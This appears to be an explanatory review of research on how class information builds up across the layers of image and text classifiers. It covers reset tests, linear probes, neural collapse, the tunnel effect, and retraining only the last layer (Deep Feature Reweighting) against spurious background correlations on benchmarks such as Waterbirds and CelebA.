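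The method did less well on text. Hoffer and colleagues trained a language model on WikiText-2, where the classes are about 33,000 words, and fixed both the head and the input word vectors. A random matrix with rows at right angles gave poor results. Such a matrix treats all classes as equally unrelated, which may suit photographs better than words. Vectors from word2vec, an earlier method that places words with similar uses close together, gave a perplexity of 81.2, against 74.1 for the fully trained model (lower is better). Since the input vectors were also fixed, the gap does not come from the head alone.

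### Fine-tuned networks on medical images

In all these experiments, the starting values were random. Matsoukas and colleagues applied the reset test to networks that started from ImageNet weights and were then trained on medical images. Resetting a layer here means restoring its ImageNet weights, so the test measures whether the network depends on the changes fine-tuning made to that layer.

The final layers of ResNet-50 were not robust to resetting. Performance also dropped after resets where the feature maps change size, much as in the ResNets of Zhang and colleagues. Vision transformers initialized entirely with ImageNet weights were robust to resetting at every depth. When Matsoukas and colleagues copied only the first blocks and filled the rest with matched random weights, the critical layers often appeared where the copied blocks ended.

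The ResNet-50 result does not contradict the finding that a head can tolerate its starting values, because Matsoukas and colleagues reset the first convolution and the residual blocks, not the head. "Final layers" here therefore means late layers in the sense used above. A plausible reading is that the late blocks held features suited to ImageNet's classes and had to change for the medical task. A direct comparison of the features before and after fine-tuning supports this, since they stayed broadly similar in ResNet-50 except in the final layers. *What is being transferred in transfer learning* reports a related pattern, in which the higher layers of transferred networks sit in tighter valleys of the loss, so smaller changes to their weights do harm.

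This version of the test comes closer to measuring specificity, because the starting values encode features for another task. Co-adaptation is still a problem, since the test can't distinguish a layer specific to ImageNet from one that changed to fit its neighbouring layers.

### Why sensitivity to a reset does not measure specificity

The head is by design the most specific layer in the network. Yet the same trained head can be ambient when reset to its initial weights and critical when reset to new random ones. Its specificity is the same in both tests, so the difference must come from how well the replacement weights match the features.

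The first layer shows the opposite mismatch. Its edge and colour filters are the most general features in an image network, but it was critical in the fully connected and VGG networks. In *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?*, Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues (2024) tested fifty versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods. They gave one layer at a time new random values and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. The first convolution was again critical, as one of only a few layers that were critical in all fifty networks. The head was another, but this was almost bound to happen because a network with a random head can only guess.

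For most other layers, the result depended on the training method. One convolution in the third stage scored 36 per cent on average, but 95 per cent in a network trained with PixMix, which alters the training images. Gavrikov and colleagues also tested networks whose feature extractors had learned from images without labels, so only the head had trained on the classes. Three of these label-free methods produced many layers in the later stages that hardly mattered. A fourth, SimCLRv2, produced none, although its layers below the head had also learned without labels.

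## Reading class information out of every layer

Linear probes directly measure how well a layer's outputs separate the classes, while resetting the layer measures how much the rest of the network depends on it. In some networks, the separation increases gradually until the last layer, while in others it is nearly complete less than halfway through.

### Training a probe at each depth

Alain and Bengio passed the training images through a trained network, fitted a separate probe to each layer's outputs, and compared the probes' errors on new images.

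Early layers produce too many numbers to probe directly. The first block of the ResNet-50 that Alain and Bengio studied outputs 256 maps of 28 by 28 values, or 200,704 numbers per image, so a probe for ImageNet's 1,000 classes would need about 200 million weights. A probe of that size could fit even random labels, so they averaged each map to one number. This discards each feature's position in the image, so the probe errors for early layers are probably too high.

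| Position in ResNet-50 | Features after averaging | Probe error on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Input pixels | 3 | 99% |
| Block 3 | 256 | 88% |
| Block 7 | 512 | 76% |
| Block 13 | 1,024 | 51% |
| Block 16 (last) | 2,048 | 31% |

The error fell at each of the 16 blocks except the eighth, where it rose by one percentage point. Accuracy was already 12 per cent at the third block, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing, and no single block accounted for most of the improvement. This network therefore has no clear border between class-agnostic and class-discriminative layers.

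Training does not explicitly require the steady improvement. The loss depends only on the head's scores, so it directly pushes only the final features to be linearly separable. Alain and Bengio regard separability in the earlier layers as a by-product.

### Readable does not mean used

Probes can read some class information from a network even before it is trained. Alain and Bengio also probed a small convolutional network for handwritten digits whose weights were still random. The probes' error fell from 8 per cent to 2 per cent across the network's layers, and most of the drop came from the first step that sets negative values to zero.

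An untrained layer can make classes easier to separate. Suppose two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each take the value $+1$ or $-1$, and the class depends on whether they are equal. No weighted sum of $x_1$ and $x_2$ separates the two classes. But if one unit computes $\max(0, x_1+x_2)$ and another computes $\max(0, -x_1-x_2)$, their sum is 2 for equal pixels and 0 for unequal ones. A layer with many random units is likely to contain some that can be combined in a similar way.

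With an untrained head, the digit network performed at chance, although a probe on its features identified the digit with 98 per cent accuracy. A successful probe therefore shows that information is available in a linear form, but not that the network uses it. A layer can also be useful even when a probe on it performs poorly, as Tamkin and colleagues found for the early layers of BERT.

Probes can also reveal layers that carry no useful signal. Alain and Bengio built a digit classifier with 128 layers and a connection that bypassed the first half. The network trained successfully, but probes showed that the bypassed half had remained unused, which could not be seen from the network's overall error.

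Another measure of class separation needs no trained probe. Waagen, Rainey and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Inter-Layer Functional Mappings of Deep Learning Models*, connect the feature vectors of two classes into a tree with the smallest possible total length. They count the links $S$ that join vectors from different classes. With $n$ vectors in each class, the score is $1 - S/n$. For 100 ducks and 100 gulls, the tree has 199 links. If the classes are thoroughly mixed, about 100 links cross between them and the score is near 0. If they are far apart, one link crosses and the score is 0.99. Waagen and colleagues compute the score at each layer before and after training, so the method includes an untrained control. But a high score does not guarantee that a linear boundary can separate the classes, because two classes can be far apart and still curve around each other.

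### Neural collapse

Features can still change a great deal after a linear boundary separates the training classes perfectly. Papyan and colleagues trained VGG networks, ResNets and DenseNets on seven image datasets, and kept training after the error on the training images had reached practically zero. As training continued, the features of each class clustered more and more tightly around their mean.

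To measure this, let $\mu_c$ be the mean feature vector of class $c$, and $\mu_G$ the mean over all classes. The within-class and between-class covariances are

$$\Sigma_W = \operatorname{Ave}_{i,c}\,(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^{\top}, \qquad \Sigma_B = \operatorname{Ave}_{c}\,(\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^{\top},$$

where $h_{i,c}$ is the feature vector of the $i$-th image in class $c$. The measure of collapse is $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger})/C$, where $C$ is the number of classes and $\dagger$ marks the pseudo-inverse, a form of matrix division. It approaches zero as the spread within classes becomes negligible compared with the distances between their means.

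With one feature, this is ordinary division. Suppose two ducks have the values 0.5 and 1.5, and two gulls have $-0.5$ and $-1.5$. The class means are $+1$ and $-1$, so $\Sigma_B = 1$ and $\Sigma_W = 0.25$, and the measure is $0.25/2 = 0.125$. Later in training, the ducks are at 0.9 and 1.1 and the gulls at $-0.9$ and $-1.1$. Now $\Sigma_W = 0.01$ and the measure is 0.005. A boundary at zero separates the classes perfectly both times, so a probe's accuracy would stay the same.

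Papyan and colleagues found three further regularities. The class means, measured from $\mu_G$, approach equal lengths and equal angles, with a cosine of $-1/(C-1)$ between any two. For three classes, the angle is 120 degrees. The rows of the head line up with the class means, and the network's answer becomes the class whose mean is nearest.

The last regularity follows from the others. If we measure features from $\mu_G$, then

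$$\lVert h-\mu_c\rVert^2 = \lVert h\rVert^2 - 2\langle \mu_c,h\rangle + \lVert\mu_c\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the same for every class, and so is the last when the means have equal lengths. The class with the largest inner product then has the nearest mean. In this state, the features already determine a good head.

This extra training usually improved accuracy on new images slightly. VGG's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 47.3 to 50.1 per cent, but DenseNet's fell from 65.0 to 62.4. Papyan and colleagues did not use data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of images. According to *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022), the deepest features in practice usually come closer to complete collapse than those of intermediate layers but do not reach it exactly.

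### Collapse before the last layer

Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues (2023), in *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse*, looked for the same regularities in the layers before the final features. At each layer, they divided the within-class variance by the total variance, $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_W)/\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_W+\Sigma_B)$, and treated the layer as collapsed if the result was below about 0.2. This is weaker than requiring a measure to tend to zero. In the ducks and gulls example, the ratio starts at the threshold, $0.25/1.25 = 0.2$, and later falls to about 0.01.

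They trained fully connected, convolutional and residual networks on four datasets of small images. In every network, collapse began at a hidden layer and continued through all later layers. In the collapsed layers, assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as using the whole network. The angles between class means took more layers to become equal, especially in the convolutional networks, where they were still uneven in the first collapsed layers.

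Collapse appears to start sharply at one layer partly because a threshold defines where it starts. Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, describe a more gradual process, with some collapse in most hidden layers and usually more in the deeper ones. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* reports a counterpart below the last layer in networks that predict numbers, so the phenomenon doesn't require classes.

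### The tunnel effect

Masarczyk and colleagues combined probes with a measure of compression and concluded that large networks split into two parts: an extractor, which makes the classes linearly separable, and a tunnel of later layers, which compress the features and add little accuracy. The tunnel starts at the first layer whose probe reaches 95 per cent of the network's final accuracy, or 98 per cent in a stricter version.

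| Network | Training data | Tunnel starts (95%) | Tunnel starts (98%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | Layer 7 | Layer 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | Layer 8 | Layer 8 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | Layer 20 | Layer 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | Layer 29 | Layer 30 |

In VGG-19, the classes were nearly linearly separable after seven or eight of the 19 layers, so most of the network came after that point. The border was less definite in ResNet-34, where the stricter threshold moved it by nine layers on CIFAR-10. The ResNet-50 that Alain and Bengio probed has no tunnel by this definition, because probe accuracy at its second-to-last block was 61 per cent, only 88 per cent of the 69 per cent reached at its last block.

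To measure compression, Masarczyk and colleagues computed the singular values of the features' covariance matrix at each layer, which give the variance along the features' main directions. They then counted the values above a thousandth of the largest to get the numerical rank. For example, if the values are 1, 0.05 and 0.0004, the rank is 2. In VGG-19 and the fully connected network, the rank fell in the tunnel to about the number of classes. Neural collapse would produce a similar rank, because ten class means measured from their common centre span at most nine directions. In ResNet-34, the rank was higher and less regular, with a spike at layer 29.

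Adding layers to the fully connected network made the tunnel longer, but it still started at layer 4. Shorter VGG networks trained from scratch performed about as well as the full VGG-19 if they had at least as many layers as its extractor, so the task did not seem to need the additional layers.

A network already trained with tunnel layers still depends on them. Their weights changed little during training, but performance dropped considerably when Masarczyk and colleagues reset them to their starting values. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that layers can matter a great deal together even when resetting any one of them does little harm. A flat probe curve shows that the classes are already separable, but the head was trained on the compressed features.

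### New classes and the cost of compression

Compression can remove distinctions that another task needs. If a network only has to tell birds from lorries, bill shape varies within a class, so suppressing it would help. But someone who later wanted to use the network's features to separate ducks from gulls would need that information.

Masarczyk and colleagues tested this by training networks on CIFAR-10 and fitting new probes for ten classes from CIFAR-100. Probes on the last layer before the tunnel were usually the most accurate. Within the tunnel, accuracy fell along with the numerical rank. They call this out-of-distribution performance, but they trained the probes on labelled images of the new classes, so the experiment measures transfer to another task.

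Networks trained on more classes had shorter tunnels, and the drop on new data came at a later layer, but the shift was often small. In VGG-19, the tunnel started at layer 8 with 30 of the CIFAR-100 classes and at layer 9 with all 100. The shift was larger for ResNet-34 on CINIC-10, another ten-class dataset, where the start moved from layer 9 with three classes to layer 17 with all ten. The number of images seemed to matter less, since the tunnel in VGG-19 started at layer 7 for both CIFAR-10 and the much larger CINIC-10.

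Masarczyk and colleagues trained VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes, then on the other five, and saved its earlier layers (the extractor) and later layers (the tunnel) after each stage. The network saved after the first stage scored 92.0 per cent on the first task. Replacing its tunnel with the one from the second stage gave 92.5 per cent, but replacing its extractor instead reduced the score to 50.7 per cent. In this case the earlier layers were specific to their task and the later ones were interchangeable, the opposite of the usual description.

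### When the tunnel weakens

All of the tunnel experiments used 32-by-32-pixel images. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues tested whether the result holds under other conditions. They trained 64 networks, mostly on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and fitted 8,604 probes to the original classes and to other datasets.

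They measured the tunnel by the loss on the other datasets. If $a_m$ is the accuracy of a probe on the best layer and $a_p$ that of a probe on the penultimate layer (the final features below the head), the share retained is

$$r = 100 \times \frac{a_p}{a_m}.$$

If a network's best layer allows 60 per cent accuracy and its penultimate layer allows 45 per cent, the network retains 75 per cent of its best accuracy. This definition avoids a problem with the earlier one. In one of the networks tested, accuracy on the other datasets began to fall at layer 9, although the probe for the original classes did not reach 95 per cent of its final accuracy until layer 14.

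On average over the other datasets, 39 of the 64 networks retained less than 80 per cent, which Harun and colleagues class as a strong tunnel. Four retained at least 95 per cent and had practically no tunnel. The following changes made a difference:

| Change | Average share retained |
|---|---|
| Adding random crops and horizontal flips in training | from 64.3% to 78.4% |
| Using 11 layers instead of 17 in a VGG-style network | from 69.4% to 89.2% |
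| Removing the first two of five pooling steps for 32-pixel images | from 64.9% to 84.4% |

Pooling that halves a side of 32 positions five times leaves a single position. Larger images also helped. One 17-layer network had a tunnel from layer 9 to 16 when trained on 32-pixel images, but only from layer 13 to 16 when trained on 224-pixel images. Across all comparisons, though, larger images had a small effect on the retained share. They had a much larger effect on a combined measure that also rewards high accuracy on the original and new data.

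To separate the number of classes from the amount of data, Harun and colleagues kept the training set at 10,000 images and divided it among 10, 50 or 100 classes. More classes greatly weakened the tunnel, while adding images with the number of classes fixed at 100 had a relatively small effect. Among eight variables analysed jointly, the number of classes had the largest positive effect on the share retained, followed by augmentation. The choice between a convolutional network and a transformer mattered least.

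Harun and colleagues also tested eight widely used networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Most had no tunnel, and the two ResNet-50s had weak ones. The researchers therefore revised the hypothesis so that the extractor grows with the diversity of the training data and can take up the whole network.

The result of exchanging tunnels did not replicate either. A ResNet-18 was trained on one half of the ImageNet-100 classes and then on the other. Replacing the tunnel from the first stage of training with the one from the second reduced accuracy on the first half from 64.0 to 37.6 per cent with small images and from 74.4 to 54.3 per cent with large ones, so the late layers had learned something specific to their classes. The two studies differ in architecture, images and number of classes, and it is unclear which difference caused the disagreement.

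### Reading from an earlier layer when the data change

Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, studied how well networks recognise the same classes under changed conditions, which is a different problem from transfer to new classes. They froze trained networks and fitted a linear classifier to each layer. They then compared the best layer below the penultimate one with the penultimate layer, which ordinary last-layer retraining uses.

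Their datasets cover several kinds of change. In Colored MNIST, colour predicts a digit's label in training but not in testing. Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiCelebA contain groups that are rare in training, such as blond men in CelebA. CIFAR-10C and CIFAR-100C contain corrupted images, and several variants of ImageNet change the images' style or contain unusually difficult images.

Uselis and Oh fitted the classifiers either to the network's original training data or to labelled data from the changed conditions (target data). For the datasets with rare groups, the table shows worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group the classifier handles worst.

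| Dataset | Original data, penultimate layer | Original data, best earlier layer | Target data, penultimate layer | Target data, best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4% | 87.1% | 92.9% | 93.0% |
| CelebA | 56.0% | 82.0% | 88.6% | 89.7% |
| MultiCelebA | 20.8% | 46.0% | 76.4% | 79.6% |

When there was no target data to fit the head on, an earlier layer was far better than the penultimate one. When the head was fitted on a target set balanced across groups, most of that advantage disappeared, and on Waterbirds it was negligible. The penultimate features therefore contained most of the information needed on Waterbirds and CelebA, but a head fitted on the unbalanced original data weighted it badly. The best-known remedy for misleading backgrounds works by changing the data the head is trained on.

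For the other kinds of change, the gains varied widely. With plenty of target data, the best earlier layer of a ResNet improved accuracy by 16.8 percentage points on Colored MNIST, 6.3 on CIFAR-10C and 1.6 on CIFAR-100C. Vision transformers gained only 1.1 points on Colored MNIST and 1.3 on CIFAR-10C, and lost 0.2 on CIFAR-100C. With classifiers fitted to the original data, the gains were 2 to 5 points on CIFAR-10C and at most about 2 on the ImageNet variants. On Colored MNIST images that followed the original pattern, the penultimate layer was best.

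Part of the advantage may come from how Uselis and Oh chose the layer. Even when they fitted classifiers only to original data, they used labelled target data to pick the best layer, and for the ImageNet variants they used the test images. The experiments with little target data have a similar weakness. On MultiCelebA, an earlier layer gained 27 points when they fitted classifiers to at most 3 per cent of the target set, but they used the rest to choose the layer and the training settings. Someone with only that few labelled examples could not make these choices as reliably.

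Choosing a fixed layer would avoid this problem. The layer just before the penultimate one did better than the penultimate layer on all three datasets with rare groups. On Waterbirds, it reached 86.7 per cent against 79.4 with original data alone, but the difference was only 0.1 points with target data. The best layer otherwise depended on the dataset. On CelebA with original data, for example, the fifth of eight layers reached 80.6 per cent.

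Uselis and Oh suggest that the penultimate features of rare groups shift more between training and test images. For each group and layer, they compared the average squared distance between training and test images with the average among training images:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \left|\,1 - \frac{\text{distance from training to test images}}{\text{distance among training images}}\,\right|.$$

The sensitivity is 0 if the two averages are equal and 0.5 if they are 15 and 10. On CelebA and MultiCelebA, rare groups had clearly higher sensitivity in the penultimate layer than in earlier ones, possibly because the network memorised the few training images from these groups and gave them representations unlike those of new images from the same groups. The measure is only indirect evidence, because a layer whose output did not depend on its input would also score well on stability.

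When the data change, class information may therefore be easier to read from an earlier layer, even if the penultimate layer is best for the original data. If a new head on the penultimate features fails, the information may still be readable one or more layers earlier.

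## Retraining only the last layer against misleading backgrounds

On Waterbirds and CelebA, Uselis and Oh recovered most of the lost accuracy by retraining the last layer on better-balanced data. Kirichenko and colleagues introduced this method in 2022 as Deep Feature Reweighting. They argue that a classifier misled by backgrounds has often learned to recognise the object too, but its last layer gives the background too much weight.

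### The Waterbirds dataset

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset to contain a spurious correlation of known strength. They cut birds out of the photographs in CUB, a collection of 200 bird species, and pasted them onto scenes from another collection. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water scenes show oceans or lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest.

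In the training set, 95 per cent of the birds in each class appear on the matching background. *ExMap* (2024) lists the sizes of the four resulting groups:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Kirichenko and colleagues list the same four numbers, but in an order that would make waterbirds on water the largest group. The correct order is clear from the original paper, which identifies waterbirds on land as the smallest group, with 56 images.

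A classifier that used only the background would get 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95 per cent) right but every image in the two small groups wrong, which is why worst-group accuracy matters here. In the validation and test sets, each class appears equally often on both backgrounds, so there are enough images to measure accuracy in the rare groups. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set when they calculate mean accuracy, so errors on ducks in forests hardly affect the mean.

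According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), three species labelled as waterbirds in this dataset are landbirds. Differences of about a point between good methods therefore mean little here.

### What the network does when the background disappears

Kirichenko and colleagues first tested whether networks misled by backgrounds could still recognise the birds. They trained ResNet-50s, starting from ImageNet weights, on several versions of Waterbirds. Without further training, they tested each network on ordinary test images and on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

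| Training images | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

When the background correlated perfectly with the type of bird in the training data, it predicted the labels as well as the bird did, and the network classified only 38.4 per cent of the worst group correctly. On images with the background removed, the same network reached 94 per cent, 1.5 points below a network trained on grey backgrounds. It could therefore recognise the birds, but a conflicting background often led it to misclassify them.

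The last row complicates this account a little. A network trained on grey backgrounds also dropped to 75.2 per cent when the backgrounds were put back, although it can't have learned the correlation from Waterbirds. Unfamiliar backgrounds can evidently lower accuracy even when they never predicted the label in training.

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared the class scores for a complete image with the scores for its bird alone and its background alone. The scores for the complete image were close to the sum of the other two. In this network, the bird and the background contribute almost independently, and the head adds their contributions.

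The effect also occurs when the bird is the misleading cue. A network trained to name the background, on data where bird and background were perfectly correlated, scored 36.1 per cent on the worst group but 92.7 per cent on images with the bird removed.

### Why balanced data change the head

The earlier example of a head with one body feature and one background feature can also show why balanced data repair the head. Call the body (core) feature $c$ and the background feature $s$, each again $+1$ or $-1$, and suppose standard training has produced the score $c + 1.5s$. A duck in a forest scores $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, so the classifier calls it a landbird. On a grey background, $s$ is roughly zero, so the duck scores about 1 and the classifier gets it right.

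Now freeze the two features and retrain their weights, $w_c$ and $w_s$. If the background matches the bird in a share $p$ of the images, the average logistic loss is

$$L = p\,\log\!\big(1+e^{-(w_c+w_s)}\big) + (1-p)\,\log\!\big(1+e^{-(w_c-w_s)}\big).$$

Its slope with respect to the background weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_s} = (1-p)\,\sigma(w_s-w_c) - p\,\sigma(-w_c-w_s), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

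At the weights 1 and 1.5, $\sigma$ is 0.622 for mismatched images and 0.076 for matching ones. With $p = 0.95$, the slope is $0.031 - 0.072 = -0.041$. Since training lowers the loss, it increases the background weight further, although the model already misclassifies every duck in a forest. With $p = 0.5$, the slope is $+0.273$, and training reduces the weight.

On balanced data, $w_s$ falls all the way to zero. When $p = 0.5$, swapping $w_s$ for $-w_s$ leaves the loss unchanged, and because the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), its lowest point for any given $w_c$ must be at $w_s = 0$. The duck in the forest then scores $w_c$, which is positive, even though its features haven't changed.

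### The procedure

Deep Feature Reweighting applies this to all the features of a real network:

1. Train the whole network on the full training set with standard training. This step needs no group labels.
2. Discard the head and compute the feature vectors of held-out images with the frozen feature extractor. Rescale each feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Keep all the held-out images from the smallest group, and draw the same number at random from every other group.
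4. Fit a new head to these images by logistic regression, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times, and average the ten sets of weights.

For two classes, with labels $y_i = \pm 1$ and $m$ balanced images, step 4 amounts to

$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i(\langle w,\,h(x_i)\rangle+b)}\big) + \lambda\sum_{j}|w_j|.$$

The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, so the new head ignores the corresponding features. This is useful on Waterbirds because only about 500 balanced images are available for 2,048 features. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy was 87.7 per cent instead of 92.9. The penalty's strength $\lambda$ is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted heads with different values of $\lambda$ on half the validation set, compared them on the other half, and refitted the head on the whole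 set with the best value.

Averaging uses more data, since each balanced draw leaves out most images from the large groups. The result is still a single linear head, whose scores are the averages of the ten heads' scores. On CelebA, one fit reached a worst-group accuracy of 85 per cent, while the average of three fits reached 88.6 per cent.

### Results on four benchmarks

The other three benchmarks use natural photographs or text. The CelebA task is to tell whether the person in a photograph has blond hair, and gender is the spurious attribute. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the classifier takes a pair of sentences and predicts whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" are common in contradictions, so the smallest of the dataset's six groups contains pairs whose second sentence follows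 from the first but includes a negation.

The task in CivilComments is to classify online comments as toxic or non-toxic. Mentions of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or Black, correlate with toxicity in its training data. Pairing each identity with each of the two labels gives 16 overlapping groups. For both text datasets, Kirichenko and colleagues used BERT instead of an image network.

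They compared the method with Group DRO, an earlier training method that Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large networks in the same paper as Waterbirds. Group DRO trains the whole network to minimise the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training images or texts in group $g$. It needs a group label for every training example, while Deep Feature Reweighting needs them only for the held-out data. The table gives worst-group accuracy, followed by mean accuracy in brackets.

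| Dataset | Standard training | Deep Feature Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% (98.1%) | 92.9% (94.2%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 46.9% (95.3%) | 88.3% (91.3%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% (82.8%) | 74.7% (82.1%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
| CivilComments | 55.6% (92.1%) | 70.1% (87.2%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

A new head raised worst-group accuracy by 9 to 41 points. Mean accuracy fell by 4 to 5 points on three datasets and by under 1 point on MultiNLI. Some drop is expected, because the background predicts the label in 95 per cent of the Waterbirds training images, and mean accuracy weights the groups in those proportions. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the rare combinations occur in use and how much errors on them matter.

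Deep Feature Reweighting came within about a point of Group DRO or beat it on three datasets, but was 3 points behind on MultiNLI. It also takes much less computation to tune, because Group DRO must retrain the whole network for every setting. Group DRO depends heavily on those settings, because a large network can fit every training image, which leaves almost no loss in any group for Group DRO to concentrate on. With ordinary settings on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO and standard training both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1 per cent. A much stronger penalty on large weights raised Group DRO to 86.7 per cent.

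The comparison is somewhat generous to Deep Feature Reweighting, which fits its head on validation data that Group DRO uses only to choose settings. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also tried two versions that fit the head on training data:

| Dataset | Head fitted on held-out data | Head fitted on training data | Same, with rare groups kept out of the first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 92.9% | 90.2% | 89.9% |
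| CelebA | 88.3% | 80.7% | 89.0% |
| MultiNLI | 74.7% | 71.5% | 73.0% |
| CivilComments | 70.1% | 58.0% | 66.5% |

In the last column, the feature extractor had never trained on the rare groups, such as ducks in forests or blond men. Before the head was replaced, these networks had a worst-group accuracy of only 21.7 per cent on CelebA and 8.4 per cent on CivilComments. Yet with a new head, their features gave better results on three of the four datasets than those of networks that had trained on the rare groups. Kirichenko and colleagues' explanation is that a network represents the rare images it trained on differently from new images of the same kind, so a head fitted to the training images works less well on new ones. Uselis and Oh measured the same kind of shift in the penultimate features of rare groups.

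Group DRO also trains the feature extractor, so it could have learned better features than standard training. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested this by retraining the head on networks trained each way. On Waterbirds, Group DRO scored 90.6 per cent and standard training 68.8 with their original heads. With retrained heads, they scored 90.0 and 91.1. Across six image and text datasets, the specialised training methods gained at most 1 to 2 points over standard training once all had new heads. Most of Group DRO's advantage came from how its head weighted the features.

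Retraining more than the last layer did not help. When the last residual block was also retrained, worst-group accuracy was 90.7 per cent on Waterbirds and 83.0 per cent on CelebA, lower than with the last layer alone. Training all layers from random weights on the same balanced data gave 35.6 and 77.8 per cent. A few hundred images are enough to fit a penalised linear layer but not to learn good image features.

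All of these gains are for groups that someone had identified and labelled in advance. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* reports that Deep Feature Reweighting performs substantially worse on coloured digits when the make-up of the rare groups changes between training and testing.

### How much the features owe to ImageNet

The image networks started from ImageNet weights, so they may have learned to recognize birds from ImageNet rather than from Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues separated the effects of the two datasets by leaving out one stage of training at a time. The table shows worst-group accuracy with a new last layer.

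| Training of the feature extractor | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the dataset | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| The dataset only, from random weights | 53.9% | 85.0% |

On Waterbirds, features from ImageNet alone were nearly enough, while a network trained from random weights on 4,795 images learned little that a new head could use. The 94 per cent on grey backgrounds is therefore weak evidence that networks learn to recognise the bird through standard training when bird and background are perfectly correlated, because this network could already recognise birds. CelebA gives better evidence. Its training set is over thirty times larger, and when a network was trained on it from random weights, a new head raised the score from 39.8 to 85.0 per cent.

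### A core feature that could not be recovered

To rule out any benefit from ImageNet pretraining, Kirichenko and colleagues trained small residual networks from random weights on images made of two halves. The top half contained the spurious feature, a handwritten 0 or 1, which are easy to tell apart. The bottom half determined the label and showed a 7 or a 9 in one dataset, a coat or a dress in another, and a car or a truck in the third.

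When the top half matched the label in 95 or 99 per cent of the training images, a new last layer could classify the bottom half almost as accurately as a network trained on the bottom half alone, on all three datasets. When the match was perfect, every original network relied on the digit in the top half and had zero accuracy on the worst group. A new last layer still did well on the 7s and 9s and on the clothes, but it failed on the cars and trucks.

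When the digit matches the label in every training image, the network can learn to give the correct answer with high confidence from the digit alone. The error $y - q$ is then close to zero, and so is the training signal $W^{\top}(y-q)$ that could have shaped the harder features, those for cars and trucks. When the digit matches in 99 per cent of images, one image in a hundred still produces a large error that the digit can't remove.

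As a control for the good results with a perfect match, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the top digits alone and then fitted new heads to classify the bottom halves, which these networks had never seen. Accuracy was 92.5 per cent for the 7s and 9s, 92.1 for the clothes and 61.4 for the vehicles, where guessing gives 50. For the clothes and the vehicles, networks trained on both halves with a perfect match did no better than this. The good result on clothes therefore doesn't show that the network had learned anything about clothes, because features learned for telling 0 from 1 would have been enough. Training on both halves clearly improved accuracy only for the 7s and 9s, from about 92 per cent to 99.

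Results on coloured digits fell between these extremes. Kirichenko and colleagues grouped the ten digits into five classes and gave each class its own colour in training. When colour always matched class, a small network had a worst-group accuracy of zero, and a new last layer raised it to 77.3 per cent. When colour matched class 95 per cent of the time, the network with a new last layer reached 91.6 per cent, close to the 94.5 per cent of a network trained without any correlation between colour and class.

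### Backgrounds and textures in ImageNet

Networks trained on ImageNet also rely on backgrounds, although nobody designed the correlations in that dataset. Using nine broad ImageNet classes, Kirichenko and colleagues fitted one head to ordinary images and another to objects pasted onto randomly chosen backgrounds. When they changed the backgrounds of test images, the prediction stayed the same 87.5 per cent of the time with the first head and 92.4 per cent with the second. When object and background came from different classes, the share of answers that matched the background fell only from 14.8 to 11.2 per cent.

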